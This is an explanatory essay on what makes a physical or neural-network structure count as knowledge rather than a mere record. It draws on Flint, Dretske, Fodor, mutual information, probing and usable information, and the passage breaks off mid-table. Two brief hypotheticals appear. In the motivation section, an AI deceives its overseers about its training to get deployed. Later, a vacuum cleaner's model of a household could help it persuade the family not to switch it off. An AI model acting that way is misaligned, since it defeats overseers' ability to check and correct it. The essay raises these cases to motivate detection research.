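# When a trained structure counts as knowledge and not just a record

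## The question and the cases used to test answers

Many physical things carry traces of the world. The rings of a tree vary with the rainfall of past years, a security camera's log varies with who walked past the door, and the numbers inside a trained neural network vary with the text or images in its training data. Few people would say that the tree knows about a past drought, but many say that a rat knows its maze or that a language model knows the capital of Austria, and they seem to mean more than that a trace is present. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists have tried to say what else knowledge requires. The main answers are that the trace must covary reliably with the world, that it must be in a form a limited system can use, that it must contribute to successful action, and that it must have a function acquired by selection (teleosemantics).

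In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), a series of posts about AI alignment, Alex Flint asks what it means physically to say that knowledge is accumulating in a region of a closed physical system, and how anyone could test that claim. He asks this without assuming that the system contains minds. In the opening post, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), Flint pictures the system as a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. It could equally be a snapshot of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. In both cases, the tester starts without a key to how the supposed knowledge is encoded, a boundary between an agent and its surroundings, or an account of how any computation inside works.

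Flint had two reasons for asking, one of which was to detect knowledge that an AI system was never meant to have. Developers produce modern AI systems by large-scale search, using an automatic procedure that adjusts a program until it scores well, and they understand rather little of how the resulting program works. Such a program might learn more than anyone intended. Flint's example is a robot vacuum cleaner that accumulates detailed knowledge of how the people in the house behave. With a good theory of knowledge, its makers might notice this before selling it, switch it off when the knowledge starts to build up, or limit what it can learn from the start. The worst case is a system that comes to understand its own training and then produces whatever outputs will persuade its overseers to deploy it. Questioning the system would not reveal this, because its answers would be part of the deception,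 so Flint wanted a test that examines the mechanism directly.

Flint's other reason concerns agency. A common model of an agent separates it from its environment and gives it a fixed internal rule for making decisions. Neither assumption fits a physical world in which the agent is made of the same stuff as everything else. Flint compares a ball rolling down a hill, a computer calculating the square root of two by successive approximation, and a team of people building a house. All of them reach a small set of end states despite disturbances, but only the builders accumulate knowledge along the way. He suggests that this may be what separates agents from other systems that settle into a target state. If so, a physical definition of knowledge would make it possible to study agency without first drawing a boundary around the agent.

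For these reasons, the definition has to give necessary and sufficient conditions, such that anything exerting goal-directed influence over the future must accumulate knowledge. It also cannot treat "agent" or "computer" as basic terms. Flint asked only for a statement of what a detector would detect, not for a practical detector.

Chris Leong, replying to the post, doubted that there is an objective fact about whether a structure holds knowledge. He argued that a collection of particles represents something only within some interpretive frame, and that how much a fact matters varies with the goal. Flint accepted that knowledge exists relative to a goal. But he asked whether there is really no objective difference between an ordinary lump of rock from space and an alien artifact inscribed with deep facts about the universe and designed so that any intelligent species could decode it.

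### The test cases

Flint tested definitions against small imagined cases. In the simplest, a computer with a camera sits in the shipping container and runs a program that scans the interior, finds a certain object and stores the object's location in memory. If someone moves the object and runs the program again, the memory cells end up in a different state. Hardly anyone would object to saying that the computer has found out where the object is.

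But the computer sits inside a case. Light from the object hits the case as well as the camera, and each photon that lands may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. Over time, the microscopic details of the case's surface come to depend on where the object is. The same thing happens on a larger scale to a rock orbiting the Earth, because light that has bounced off the Earth leaves traces of human affairs in the rock.

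The next case is a data recorder, a computer that stores every image its camera takes and does nothing else with them. It contrasts with a machine that builds a model of its surroundings from the same images and then discards the images. The recorder has every observation contained in the model, plus a great deal that the model leaves out. A later post in the series, *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, puts the recorder in a go-kart. The kart drives straight until it bumps into a wall, makes a small correction and carries on, while an onboard hard drive fills up with sensor readings that play no part in the steering.

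Another test case is a rock considered as a map of itself. Any object matches its own configuration exactly, so in one sense a rock contains complete information about itself. Flint compares it with a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor, which seems to be a real case of a system learning about itself.

In the last case, a ship's crew draw an accurate chart of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone has used the chart or passed it on. In one version, the ship was heading all along into a storm that was certain to destroy it, though no one aboard knew this, so the chart never had a chance of guiding anybody. Even so, a visitor who came aboard on the way would have seen the crew drawing a good chart.

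Flint judges that the computer and the ship accumulate knowledge and that the case and the rocks do not. He thinks the recorder has some, but that it would be odd to say it has more than the machine with the model. These are intuitions, and some commenters did not share them. One was willing to count the microscopic traces in the rock as knowledge. Another saw little wrong with saying only that the doomed ship had been acquiring information.

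Flint has a stronger argument than intuition for the ship. If his vacuum cleaner were building a model of human psychology, he would want to know about it even if the machine never acted on it, and under a definition that requires action he would find out too late. His worry about the recorder has a similar basis. Stored video of people bothers him much less than a model of people does, even if the video contains all the data needed to build the model.

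### Record, representation, belief and knowledge

Some of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things. In this report, a *structure* is any physical arrangement in a system, lasting or temporary, whether or not it is about anything. A *record* is a structure that carries information about something, whether or not the system can use that information. For example, a tree ring is a record of rainfall.

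A *representation* stands for something and can therefore be right or wrong about it. Its *content* is how it represents that thing to be. A representation differs from a record because it can be wrong. A narrow tree ring may come from a dry summer or from insects that stripped the leaves, and if a scientist wrongly blames drought, the error is in the scientist's explanation, not in the ring. A chart that puts a headland five miles too far north *misrepresents* the coast. A blank sheet of paper does not, because it has no content.

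A *belief* is a representation that the system takes to be true, rather than one it only entertains, supposes or attributes to someone else. A novelist can represent a murder without believing that it happened. The distinction matters for language models because they produce the words of liars and fictional characters as readily as encyclopedia text.

Knowledge requires still more. On the traditional analysis, someone knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), the clearest twentieth-century statements of this analysis came from its critics. The most famous critic, Gettier (1963), describes in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* two men, Smith and Jones, who have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and has just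 counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true, and he believes it with good reason, but he did not know it, because it was true only by luck. Philosophers have since proposed many repairs to the analysis, but none has won wide acceptance.

Some philosophers also deny that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford described a man called Albert who thinks he is guessing but correctly answers several questions on English history, including the year Queen Elizabeth died. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that Albert believes it tacitly, or that an answer given with so little confidence does not express knowledge. Some epistemologists also recognise a lighter sense of "know" that requires only true belief,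 as when someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria and just wants a count of correct answers. Most talk of what a neural network knows probably uses the word in something like this sense. Flint instead uses "knowledge" to mean information that is ready to be acted on, and he concedes that this may stretch the ordinary word.

Flint ended his series with a review of the philosophical literature, which disappointed him. He thought much of it was about what people mean when they say "I know" or "I believe", and that nearly all of it assumed a subject who already has beliefs. Someone studying an uninterpreted machine cannot assume this. They have to work out which of the machine's states, if any, are beliefs before they can ask whether a belief is justified. The complaint is fair, though process reliabilism comes closer to what Flint needed. It holds that a belief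 is justified when the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. An engineer could in principle measure that tendency in a machine, but only after identifying the machine's beliefs.

### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a long calculation. The network takes in a piece of text or an image as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which turns one list into another. In the simplest kind of network a layer computes

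*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

where *x* is the list coming in and *h* the list going out, *W* is a table of numbers, *b* is a further list of numbers, and *f* is some fixed simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers in *W* and *b* are the network's *weights*. They stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers in *h* are its *activations*, which the network computes afresh for every input.

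*Training* sets the weights, which start out random. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output falls from the desired one, works out which direction of change in each weight would shrink the error, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. It repeats this a vast number of times. For a language model in the first stage of training, the desired output is the next fragment of a text from the training data. No programmer decides what a particular weight should stand for, which is why Flint's question arises for these systems and not for an ordinary spreadsheet.

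A claim about what a network knows may concern its weights or its activations. A model that can name the capital of Austria has that ability even while it is stored on a disk and not running, so whatever underlies the ability must be in the weights. Information about the current input, such as the fact that it mentions Vienna, can show up only in the activations. Weights and activations also call for different methods. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies a model that is given another network's weights as text and cannot run that network, and compares the task to reading a program rather than observing a computation. Most research on what networks represent studies activations.

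Its commonest tool is the *probe*, a small model trained to read a chosen variable out of a network's activations. Suppose the variable is whether a sentence is in the past tense. A researcher collects several thousand sentences, labels each one as past or not, runs them all through the network and saves the activations at one layer. The probe then learns to predict the label from the saved activations. A typical probe computes

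*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*u*·*h* + *c*))

where *p* is the estimated probability that the sentence is in the past tense, *h* is the list of activations, and *u* and *c* are numbers that the probe learns. The term *u*·*h* is just a weighted sum of the activations. The researcher then checks the probe on sentences it has not seen. If it does well, the layer carries information about tense, and the list *u* gives a direction in the space of activations along which past and non-past sentences separate. Computational linguists first used probes to look for grammatical properties such as parts of speech. By now, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, researchers also use them to detect behaviours that a model has not openly shown.

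A probe finds only a correlation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this as one of the method's two main difficulties, along with the need for well-defined concepts and carefully chosen data. A probe can reach high accuracy on information that the rest of the network never uses, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) also notes.

Researchers test whether the network uses the information through *interventions*, which are deliberate changes to activations or weights. In the example, the researcher would run the network on a past-tense sentence, pause at the chosen layer, shift the activations along *u* towards the non-past side, and let the remaining layers finish running. If the network then continues the text as though the sentence had been in the present tense, later layers were relying on something that the shift altered.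 If nothing changes, the probe may have found information that the network doesn't use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that probing and intervening together offer natural ways to test whether a language model relies on representations at all. Precise interventions are easier in networks than in brains, because a researcher can read and set every number in a network, while stimulating or silencing brain tissue often affects a whole region at once.

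### Four aspects of use

Probes and interventions answer different questions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, provides a vocabulary for keeping those questions apart. It distinguishes four things people may mean when they call an internal state a representation: that it carries information, that the information is useful, that it is in a usable format, and that the system actually uses it. One of the paper's examples is a rat looking for food in a maze.

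A state of the rat's brain, such as a pattern of firing across a group of neurons, carries information about a feature of the maze if the state depends statistically on that feature. By this standard, the rat's brain may well carry information about where the cheese is and about the texture of the walls.

Information is useful if it bears on the system's goals, as the location of the cheese does. Wall texture doesn't matter to a rat trying to solve the maze, but it would to a rat looking for a place to climb out. Usefulness therefore depends on how an observer describes the task. Texture may become useful if the task is described as "finding food" rather than "getting through the maze", because the rat could climb the wall to reach food elsewhere.

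The format is usable if later stages of processing can extract the information. Researchers commonly test this with a linear decoder, a simple probe of the kind described above, because they assume that the next stage of the brain or network can extract whatever a weighted sum can. Information can be useful without being usable, and vice versa. The retina's output contains the information needed to tell a cat from a dog, which is often worth knowing, but the brain has to process the signal further before a simple decoder can tell them apart. Wall texture might be easy to decode but of no use to the rat.

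Whether a system actually uses information depends on cause and effect. An experimenter might easily read the location of the cheese from a group of neurons that has no influence on where the rat goes or on anything else in its brain. The information is useful and its format is usable, but the rat does not use it. Decoding alone would never reveal this, so the experimenter would have to alter the activity and see whether the rat's path changed. The effect need not be immediate, since a state that only changes what the rat remembers is also in use.

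Baker and colleagues decline to say which of these a state must have to be a representation, and remark that even they may not agree on a single concept. They sort research into three levels. At the first, any state that carries information counts as a representation, including a mere record. A person's heart rate, for example, represents their excitement. The second level requires the information to be useful or in a usable format, and the third requires that it actually be used. Baker and colleagues insist that the later levels are no more correct than the earlier ones and only suit different projects. That tolerance makes sense for a survey of three disciplines, but it is harder to maintain for someone in Flint's position, who must judge one machine and decide whether to switch it off.

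The four aspects do not cover how a state came to have its role. Some researchers, especially philosophers, also require that a history of selection supported the state's current role in guiding behaviour.

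## Knowledge as reliable covariation with the world

On the simplest account of knowledge, a system knows about some part of the world when its internal states covary reliably with that part. A barometer's needle, for example, covaries with air pressure, which is why people can learn the pressure by reading it. They could learn nothing from a needle that moved at random or never moved.

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed this view at length in a 1981 book. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) explains that he wanted a notion of information that did not depend on an interpreter. Many cognitive scientists thought of information as something that minds assign to otherwise meaningless events. Dretske thought this assumed what he wanted to explain, namely why a person can interpret incoming signals and a television set cannot. Flint similarly asked for a test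 of knowledge that did not begin with minds or agents.

### Dretske's definition

For Dretske, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if

*P*(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while *P*(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability of there being petrol is 1. The *k* allows for the fact that one signal can tell two people different things. A chess player who hears that a knight is not on a certain square also learns where it is, if they already know that other pieces occupy every other square it could have reached.

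The probabilities have to reflect laws, not coincidences. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in but not about the room next door, even if that room is also at 72°F, because it would have read the same had the other room been freezing.

Dretske gives three arguments for the severe requirement that the probability be exactly 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is large, but less than 0.9 probable that it is both. The signal would then carry each piece of information without carrying the two together. Second, information could be lost through repeated copying even if every copy met the threshold. If a photocopy is a 0.91 guide to the original, and a copy of that copy is a 0.91 guide to the first copy, the second copy may be only a 0.83 guide to the original. Third, someone who draws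 a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones does not know that it is red. A higher threshold would not help, because the holder of one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets does not know that it will lose.

On this theory, you know something when the information that it is true causes you to believe it. Suppose a friend has arranged to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again. If that pattern makes you believe that the friend has arrived, you know it. If any knock would have convinced you, and other people might have been at the door, you don't know it, even though your belief is true and the right person caused it. Similarly, you can't know that Jimmy has come home by seeing him walk in if it might well have been his twin.

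The theory can handle Gettier's case of the two job applicants. Smith had excellent evidence that Jones would get the job, but he could not have had the information that Jones would get it, because no signal carries false information. The theory also allows a dog or a frog to know things without having reasons for them. It gives brains no special status, so anyone who can estimate the relevant probabilities can apply its first half to a gauge, a neuron or a computer chip. The best case for the view is probably that covariation is objective and measurable, and that it explains why knowledge is tied to truth.

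The obvious objection is that hardly anything has a probability of exactly 1. A voltmeter's spring may weaken, and a sane adult might in principle be hallucinating an entire football game. Dretske replies that whenever we talk about information, we treat some conditions as fixed, which he calls channel conditions, and judge how other things depend on each other given those conditions. He compares this to calling a refrigerator empty when it still contains dust and air. He admits that the choice of which conditions to fix is partly pragmatic.

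In *Probability and information*, Suppes (1983) objects that this deals with malfunctions but not with ordinary measurement error. Since the eighteenth century, scientists have treated some error as irreducible because it has no single cause that anyone could find and remove. That seems right, and it matters for neural networks, whose internal states almost never track anything perfectly. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) argues that Dretske's account of knowledge cannot succeed without some theory of justification after all.

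### Throwing information away

Nothing so far distinguishes a person from a camera log. Dretske accepts that voltmeters, thermometers and radios carry information in his sense. He thinks people differ from these instruments in how they encode and use information, and above all in what they discard.

In the chapter *Sensation and Perception*, Dretske (1981) distinguishes two ways a signal can carry a fact. The signal carries the fact in *digital* form if it carries no more specific information about the thing, and in *analog* form if it does. These are not the usual meanings of the words. If someone tells you that a cup has coffee in it, you get that fact in digital form. A photograph gives you the fact in analog form, because it cannot show that there is coffee in the cup without also showing roughly how much there is and what the cup looks like.

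Dretske illustrates the conversion of information from analog to digital form with a device for novice drivers. A car can travel at any of 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 miles per hour. Its speedometer registers the exact speed, which takes about 6.65 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A converter turns the reading into one of four tones, one for each gear. The third tone sounds at any speed from 25 to 49, which narrows 100 possibilities to 25 and so carries 2 bits. The conversion loses more than 4 bits, but the device now responds in the same way to 32 and 43 miles per hour, which Dretske considers a primitive form of classification.

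He argues that recognition in general works like this. A program that recognises the letter A has to ignore the size, typeface and orientation of each particular A. If it passed on everything it received, it would be "merely a sophisticated transducer", a device that only changes the form of a signal. A child who has not yet learned what daffodils are may see them more sharply than a short-sighted teacher does. She gets enough information from the flowers, but she can't yet extract from it the fact that they are daffodils.

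This gives Dretske an answer to the record problem. A camera log carries an object's location along with countless other details, and nothing in the recorder separates it out. But the answer is incomplete, because a dirty lens also loses detail. The lost details have to be the irrelevant ones, and Dretske speaks of a unit whose function is to extract pertinent information in order to modify the output. "Function" and "pertinent" are not terms of probability theory. Dretske also says that the tone device lacks some essential features of a perceiving and thinking system, in particular the ability to learn to divide up the speeds differently.

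### Mutual information and the computer's case

Dretske's definition concerns single signals and is all or nothing. Flint tried out a graded measure, *mutual information*, which is the number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average. The uncertainty about a variable *X* is its entropy,

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all the values *x* that *X* can take. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is

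*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*X*, *Y*)

where *H*(*X*, *Y*) is the entropy of the two taken together. If *X* and *Y* have nothing to do with each other, their separate entropies add up to the joint one and the mutual information is zero.

Flint's computer looks for an object in a shipping container. If the object is equally likely to be in any of eight places, the entropy of its position is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Once the computer has stored the position, its memory also has an entropy of 3 bits. Their joint entropy is still only 3 bits, because each determines the other. The mutual information is therefore 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits.

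Now suppose the camera log records the position along with 1,000 bits of unrelated detail about dust and lighting. The log has an entropy of 1,003 bits, and the joint entropy of the log and the position is also 1,003 bits. The mutual information between the log and the position is 3 + 1,003 − 1,003, which is 3 bits again.

Unlike Dretske's definition, mutual information tolerates error. If the computer stores the right place nine times out of ten, and otherwise one of the other seven at random, no state of its memory makes any position certain, so by Dretske's definition the memory carries no information about where the object is. Its mutual information with the position is still about 2.25 bits.

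A single snapshot of the container would not be enough to calculate mutual information, because it depends on how often different arrangements occur together. Flint imagines resetting the container many times with the object in different places and comparing the results. This would take a vast number of trials, but it has the great advantage that the tester would not need to know how the computer encodes positions, or even that it is a computer.

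But the same procedure would pick out the computer's case, because light from the object leaves an imprint there too. The case also has 3 bits of mutual information with the object's position if its microscopic pattern differs for each of the eight places, or 1 bit if the pattern differs only between the left and right halves of the container. Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, since the measure doesn't capture whether the information is useful or accessible.

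Self-knowledge causes a different problem, because the mutual information between anything and itself is its entropy (*H*(*X*) + *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*, *X*) = *H*(*X*)). A computer that draws a circuit diagram of its own processor therefore scores no higher for doing so, and even a rock gets the maximum score. One commenter suggested looking at the part of the computer where the knowledge builds up. The mutual information does rise if the tester treats the processor and the memory that holds the diagram as separate and compares them. But the tester then has to know how to divide the computer into parts. Comparing the memory with the whole computer would not work, since the whole includes the memory and the result is the memory's entropy.

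Flint tried to repair the definition with what he calls a *digital abstraction layer*, a way of grouping a system's detailed physical states so that anyone who knows the system's current group can predict the next one. (Here "digital" has its ordinary sense, not Dretske's.) A memory cell can hold its electrons in a huge number of arrangements, but an engineer who knows only whether each cell is high or low can work out what the computer will do next. Similarly, the atoms in DNA can sit in many slightly different positions, but only the bases matter, and each is one of four, so it holds 2 bits. Flint proposed to count only the information in such groups, which includes genomes and computer memories but excludes stray marks on a computer's case.

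He thought that this also solved the problem of self-knowledge, which a system would gain when the mutual information between its groups and its detailed states increased. This is doubtful, because the detailed state always determines which group the system is in, so the mutual information between them is just the entropy of the groups. A computer would increase that entropy by filling its memory with random digits, just as it would by drawing a diagram of its processor.

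### Models made from stored data

A data recorder passes the test of the digital abstraction layer because its files are ordinary computer memory. Flint objects that the test rates the recorder too highly, since a machine that turns the same images into a model and then deletes the images can never score higher on mutual information.

This follows from a theorem called the *data processing inequality*. If *X* affects *Z* only by way of *Y*, then

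*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

The proof is short. The information that *Y* and *Z* together carry about *X* can be added up in either order:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*)

Here *I*(*X*; *Z* | *Y*) is the information *Z* adds about *X* once *Y* is known. It is zero because all the information *Z* carries about *X* comes from *Y*. The last term, *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*), cannot be negative, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) cannot exceed *I*(*X*; *Y*).

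Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner stores video of the household where it works and computes a model of the family's habits from that video. By the data processing inequality, the model has no more mutual information with the household than the video has, however clever the computation. The video and the model together also have no more than the video alone. The same limit applies separately to each variable of interest, such as when the family goes to bed.

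The finished model could, however, contain more information about the family than the video did if programmers had built facts about human habits into the software. Even then, computing the model would have added nothing to the total information in the machine, because those facts were there from the start.

Flint finds this result unacceptable because the vacuum cleaner's model would worry him far more than its video. A process that turns observations into a model someone can act on should count as a gain in knowledge.

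Dretske would agree about the gain. His theory avoids the objection because it does not measure knowledge by the number of bits. For Dretske, the loss of information that looks like a defect in Flint's measure is what makes classification possible. But he then needs a way to distinguish useful loss from forgetting, and mutual information doesn't provide one.

### Replies in favour of mutual information

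Some of Flint's commenters thought he had given up too early. One pointed out that the imprint on the case consists of very subtle differences, so a less precise instrument would miss the 3 bits there but still find them in the memory. Another made a similar point about stability. If a rock on the moon sat a couple of atoms' width further to the left, it would not end up with the same information about human history, but a ship's crew displaced by that much would still draw the same chart of the coast.

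Another reply concerned the tester's prior, the probabilities assigned before looking. The commenter compared the imprint to a message encrypted with a random key. If each binary digit of the message is flipped or kept according to a fair coin toss, the resulting cipher has no mutual information with the message unless the reader has the key. The marks on the case likewise depend on the object and on every other source of light, so a tester who is uncertain about those other sources should find that the marks carry little information about the object.

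The cipher works only because the coin is fair and the key is unknown, though. If each spot on the case registers whether the object is on the left or the right, and is correct 60 percent of the time, one spot carries only about 0.03 bits. But a majority vote of a thousand spots with independent errors would almost certainly be correct. Cruder measurement is the better reply, but the tester has to choose how crude to make it. Neither reply resolves the problem of the data recorder, because its files are robust and nearly free of noise.

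Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents for AI alignment, proposes starting with basic definitions, such as "knowledge is just mutual information", and building the more complicated kinds of knowledge from them. In this broad sense, any physical object can know about an event that left a trace on it. Demski defines know-how as the ability to take part successfully in a pattern, so even a screw knows how to fit a threaded hole of the right size. An object learns, relative to a goal, if experience tends to increase the range of situations in which it achieves that goal. Information is *accessible* relative to a goal if having it makes the object better at achieving that goal. An event near a sleeping person may rearrange a few of their cells, but if this never helps them do anything, the information is not accessible.

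Flint liked the simplicity of this, and the idea that know-how might consist of fitting an environment. He asked how Demski would define a goal in physical terms. Another commenter wondered how the approach differed from Flint's existing method of proposing a simple definition, finding where it failed and refining it.

Demski's proposal separates the case from the memory, but only by accessibility. The answer also depends on the goal. A vacuum cleaner's model of the family may be useless for cleaning but very useful for persuading them not to switch it off, so a tester who checked only the cleaning goal would miss it. Other researchers have tried to define accessibility by the reader's limits instead of by a goal, which leads to the measures in the next section.

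### How a state can be wrong

Even a perfect measure of covariation would leave out error. Representations can be wrong about their subjects, and information, as Dretske defines it, cannot be. Two things can correlate more or less well, but as Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, remarks, there is no such thing as a miscorrelation. (The title refers to the University of Wisconsin, where Dretske taught.)

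Suppose horses reliably cause a certain brain state in an animal, and cows on dark nights cause it too. We would naturally say that the state means *horse* and that the animal is mistaken about the cows. But we could also say that it means *horse or cow on a dark night*, which would make the animal right every time. Philosophers call the problem of ruling out this second reading the *disjunction problem*, because the reading is a disjunction, a claim of the form "this or that".

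Covariation gives the wrong content for a state that represents horses but also occurs when an animal mistakes a cow in the dark for a horse. Suppose the animal meets 1,000 things, of which 100 are horses and 20 are cows in the dark, and the state occurs for exactly those 120. Given the state, the probability of a horse is only 100/120, or 0.83, while the probability of a horse or a cow in the dark is 1. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so it selects the disjunction. Mutual information is also higher for the disjunction, at about 0.53 bits, than for horses alone, at about 0.39.

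Dretske's solution was that a state gets its meaning during learning. He compares it to a map, on which map-makers use blue ink to carry information about water, so a blue patch means water even if it is mistakenly placed on dry land. In a brain, training gives a structure its meaning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects her until some structure in her head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", her belief is false because the structure she used still means "bird".

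Fodor doubts that learning ever stops at a definite moment, and points out that the theory leaves no way for innate representations to be false. His main objection concerns what would have happened during training. Suppose the animal learns only from horses, in daylight, and makes no mistakes. After training, it meets a cow in the dark, and the state occurs. But the state would presumably also have occurred if the animal had met a cow in the dark during training. Training therefore set up a dependence on either horses or cows seen in the dark, so the later response is not a mistake.

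Dretske cannot easily dismiss this as speculation, because he uses the same kind of test. Every sample of water that a child learns from contains oxygen. To explain why she has not learned the concept *oxygen*, he asks how she would respond to rust or air.

One possible reply to Fodor is that the teacher would have corrected the response to the cow. Fodor objects that this makes content depend on the teacher's intentions, when the theory was supposed to explain content without relying on anyone's intentions. The problem is especially clear in a neural network, because engineers know exactly when training ended. If the training photographs included no cows at dusk, they cannot settle on their own whether the network learned *horse* or *horse or cow at dusk*. Saying that the people who labelled the photographs would have marked such a cow as a cow again relies on what those people had in mind.

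Another strategy is to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions, which would leave out dark nights. But it is hard to say which conditions are normal. Fodor describes a coin in his pocket whose diameter varies slightly with both the air temperature and the heat of his body. Nothing about the coin determines which of these its diameter represents and which is a background condition. The question has an answer for a thermometer, because people made it to measure temperature. Fodor concluded that the distinction was secure only for things that have a purpose, and Dretske refined his own appeal to functions in a 1988 book.

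Fodor later tried to do without purposes. Under his theory of *asymmetric dependence*, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the state in the example means *horse* if three conditions hold. First, it is a law that horses cause the state. Second, anything else that causes it does so only because horses do, while horses would cause it even if those other things didn't. Third, this dependence holds at a single time and is not just a matter of history. On this account, cows on dark nights produce the state only because they look like horses. If horses stopped producing it, cows would stop too. If cows stopped, perhaps because the animal's night vision improved, horses would still produce it.

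The requirement of a single time is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean *food*. Once the dog has learned the response, the bell's effect no longer depends on the food.

The most serious objection is that the theory seems to assume what it should explain. A brain state is a physical event, and many things should be able to produce it independently of horses, such as an electrode in the right place. It is also hard to see why a cow's power to produce the state should depend on a horse's. One could answer that the state means *horse* and that the animal takes the cow for a horse, but that answer relies on the meaning that the dependence is supposed to explain.

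Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, adds a problem about things nobody can tell apart. He imagines a substance that is chemically different from water, but the difference shows only in gravity too strong for any human to survive. Wherever water can make someone think "water", this substance can too, so neither causal link depends on the other in the one-sided way the theory requires. Yet the word intuitively refers only to water. Fodor suggested counting only substances that had in fact caused someone to use the word. Boghossian replies that traces of the substance might be in our lakes, where it would sometimes cause people to say "water" but would still be only an impurity.

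There is no general agreement on how to separate the causes that fix a state's meaning from those that do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same difficulty in one attempt after another, which is that the proposed criterion tends to rely on the notion of meaning it was supposed to explain.

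## Knowledge as information that a limited system can use

Flint thinks that a robot vacuum cleaner's model of a household is a greater gain in knowledge than its stored video. If so, the data processing inequality means that the difference can't lie in the quantity of information. One answer is that it lies in the form of the information. Every real system has limited time, memory and computing power, so it can't use information that would take it a million years to extract.

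### Digital abstraction layers

Flint's digital abstraction layer, a grouping of detailed states in which each group predicts the next, is a simple version of this idea. Let *F* be the law that takes each detailed state *s* of a system to the next one, and let *g* sort the detailed states into groups. The sorting is a digital abstraction layer if there is a rule *G* such that

*g*(*F*(*s*)) = *G*(*g*(*s*))

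for every *s*.

Flint gives the example of a construction in Conway's Game of Life that itself runs the Game of Life. Each of its large cells consists of thousands of small ones, with machinery in between to pass signals. If an observer groups the arrangements of small cells by which large cells are on, the current group determines the next. This doesn't work if the groups are based on whether each row contains an odd or even number of live small cells.

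Flint wanted to exclude the faint marks that light leaves on a computer's case, but the definition may not do so, because a mark that never changes also predicts its own next state. A further condition might help, such as requiring the groups to affect one another. But the definition would still admit an encrypted file that nobody can read, just as it admits the data recorder. A digital abstraction layer determines which physical differences count as digits, but not how much work it takes to get a fact from those digits.

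### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a measure of information that accounts for the computation needed to use it. They give the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly worthless to anyone else.

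Let *X* be what a reader sees, *Y* what the reader wants to predict, and *V* the set of prediction methods available to the reader. Each method *f* in *V* takes an observation *x* and gives a probability *f*[*x*](*y*) to each possible answer *y*. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty under the best available method,

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*)

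and *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the same quantity when the reader sees nothing. (Strictly, the minimum may be a limit that no single method reaches.) The usable information is the difference:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

If *V* contains every possible method, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that the reader always be able to ignore *X*, so usable information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative in a single case, when the reader would have predicted better without *X*.

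Suppose a machine records whether an object is on the left (*Y* = 0) or the right (*Y* = 1), with each equally likely. It tosses a fair coin and stores the result as a bit *A*. It then stores a second bit *B*, which equals *A* if the object is on the left and differs from *A* if it is on the right. *Y* is the *exclusive-or* of *A* and *B*, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Neither bit alone gives any information about *Y*. An unrestricted reader can compare them and learn *Y* for certain, which reduces the reader's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, so the usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

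A linear reader can only compute a score *z* = *u*₁*A* + *u*₂*B* + *c* and convert it into a probability 1 / (1 + *e*^−*z*) that *Y* is 1, as a typical probe does. The possible scores are:

| *A* | *B* | *Y* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *c* |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *c* |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *u*₁ + *c* |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *u*₂ + *c* |

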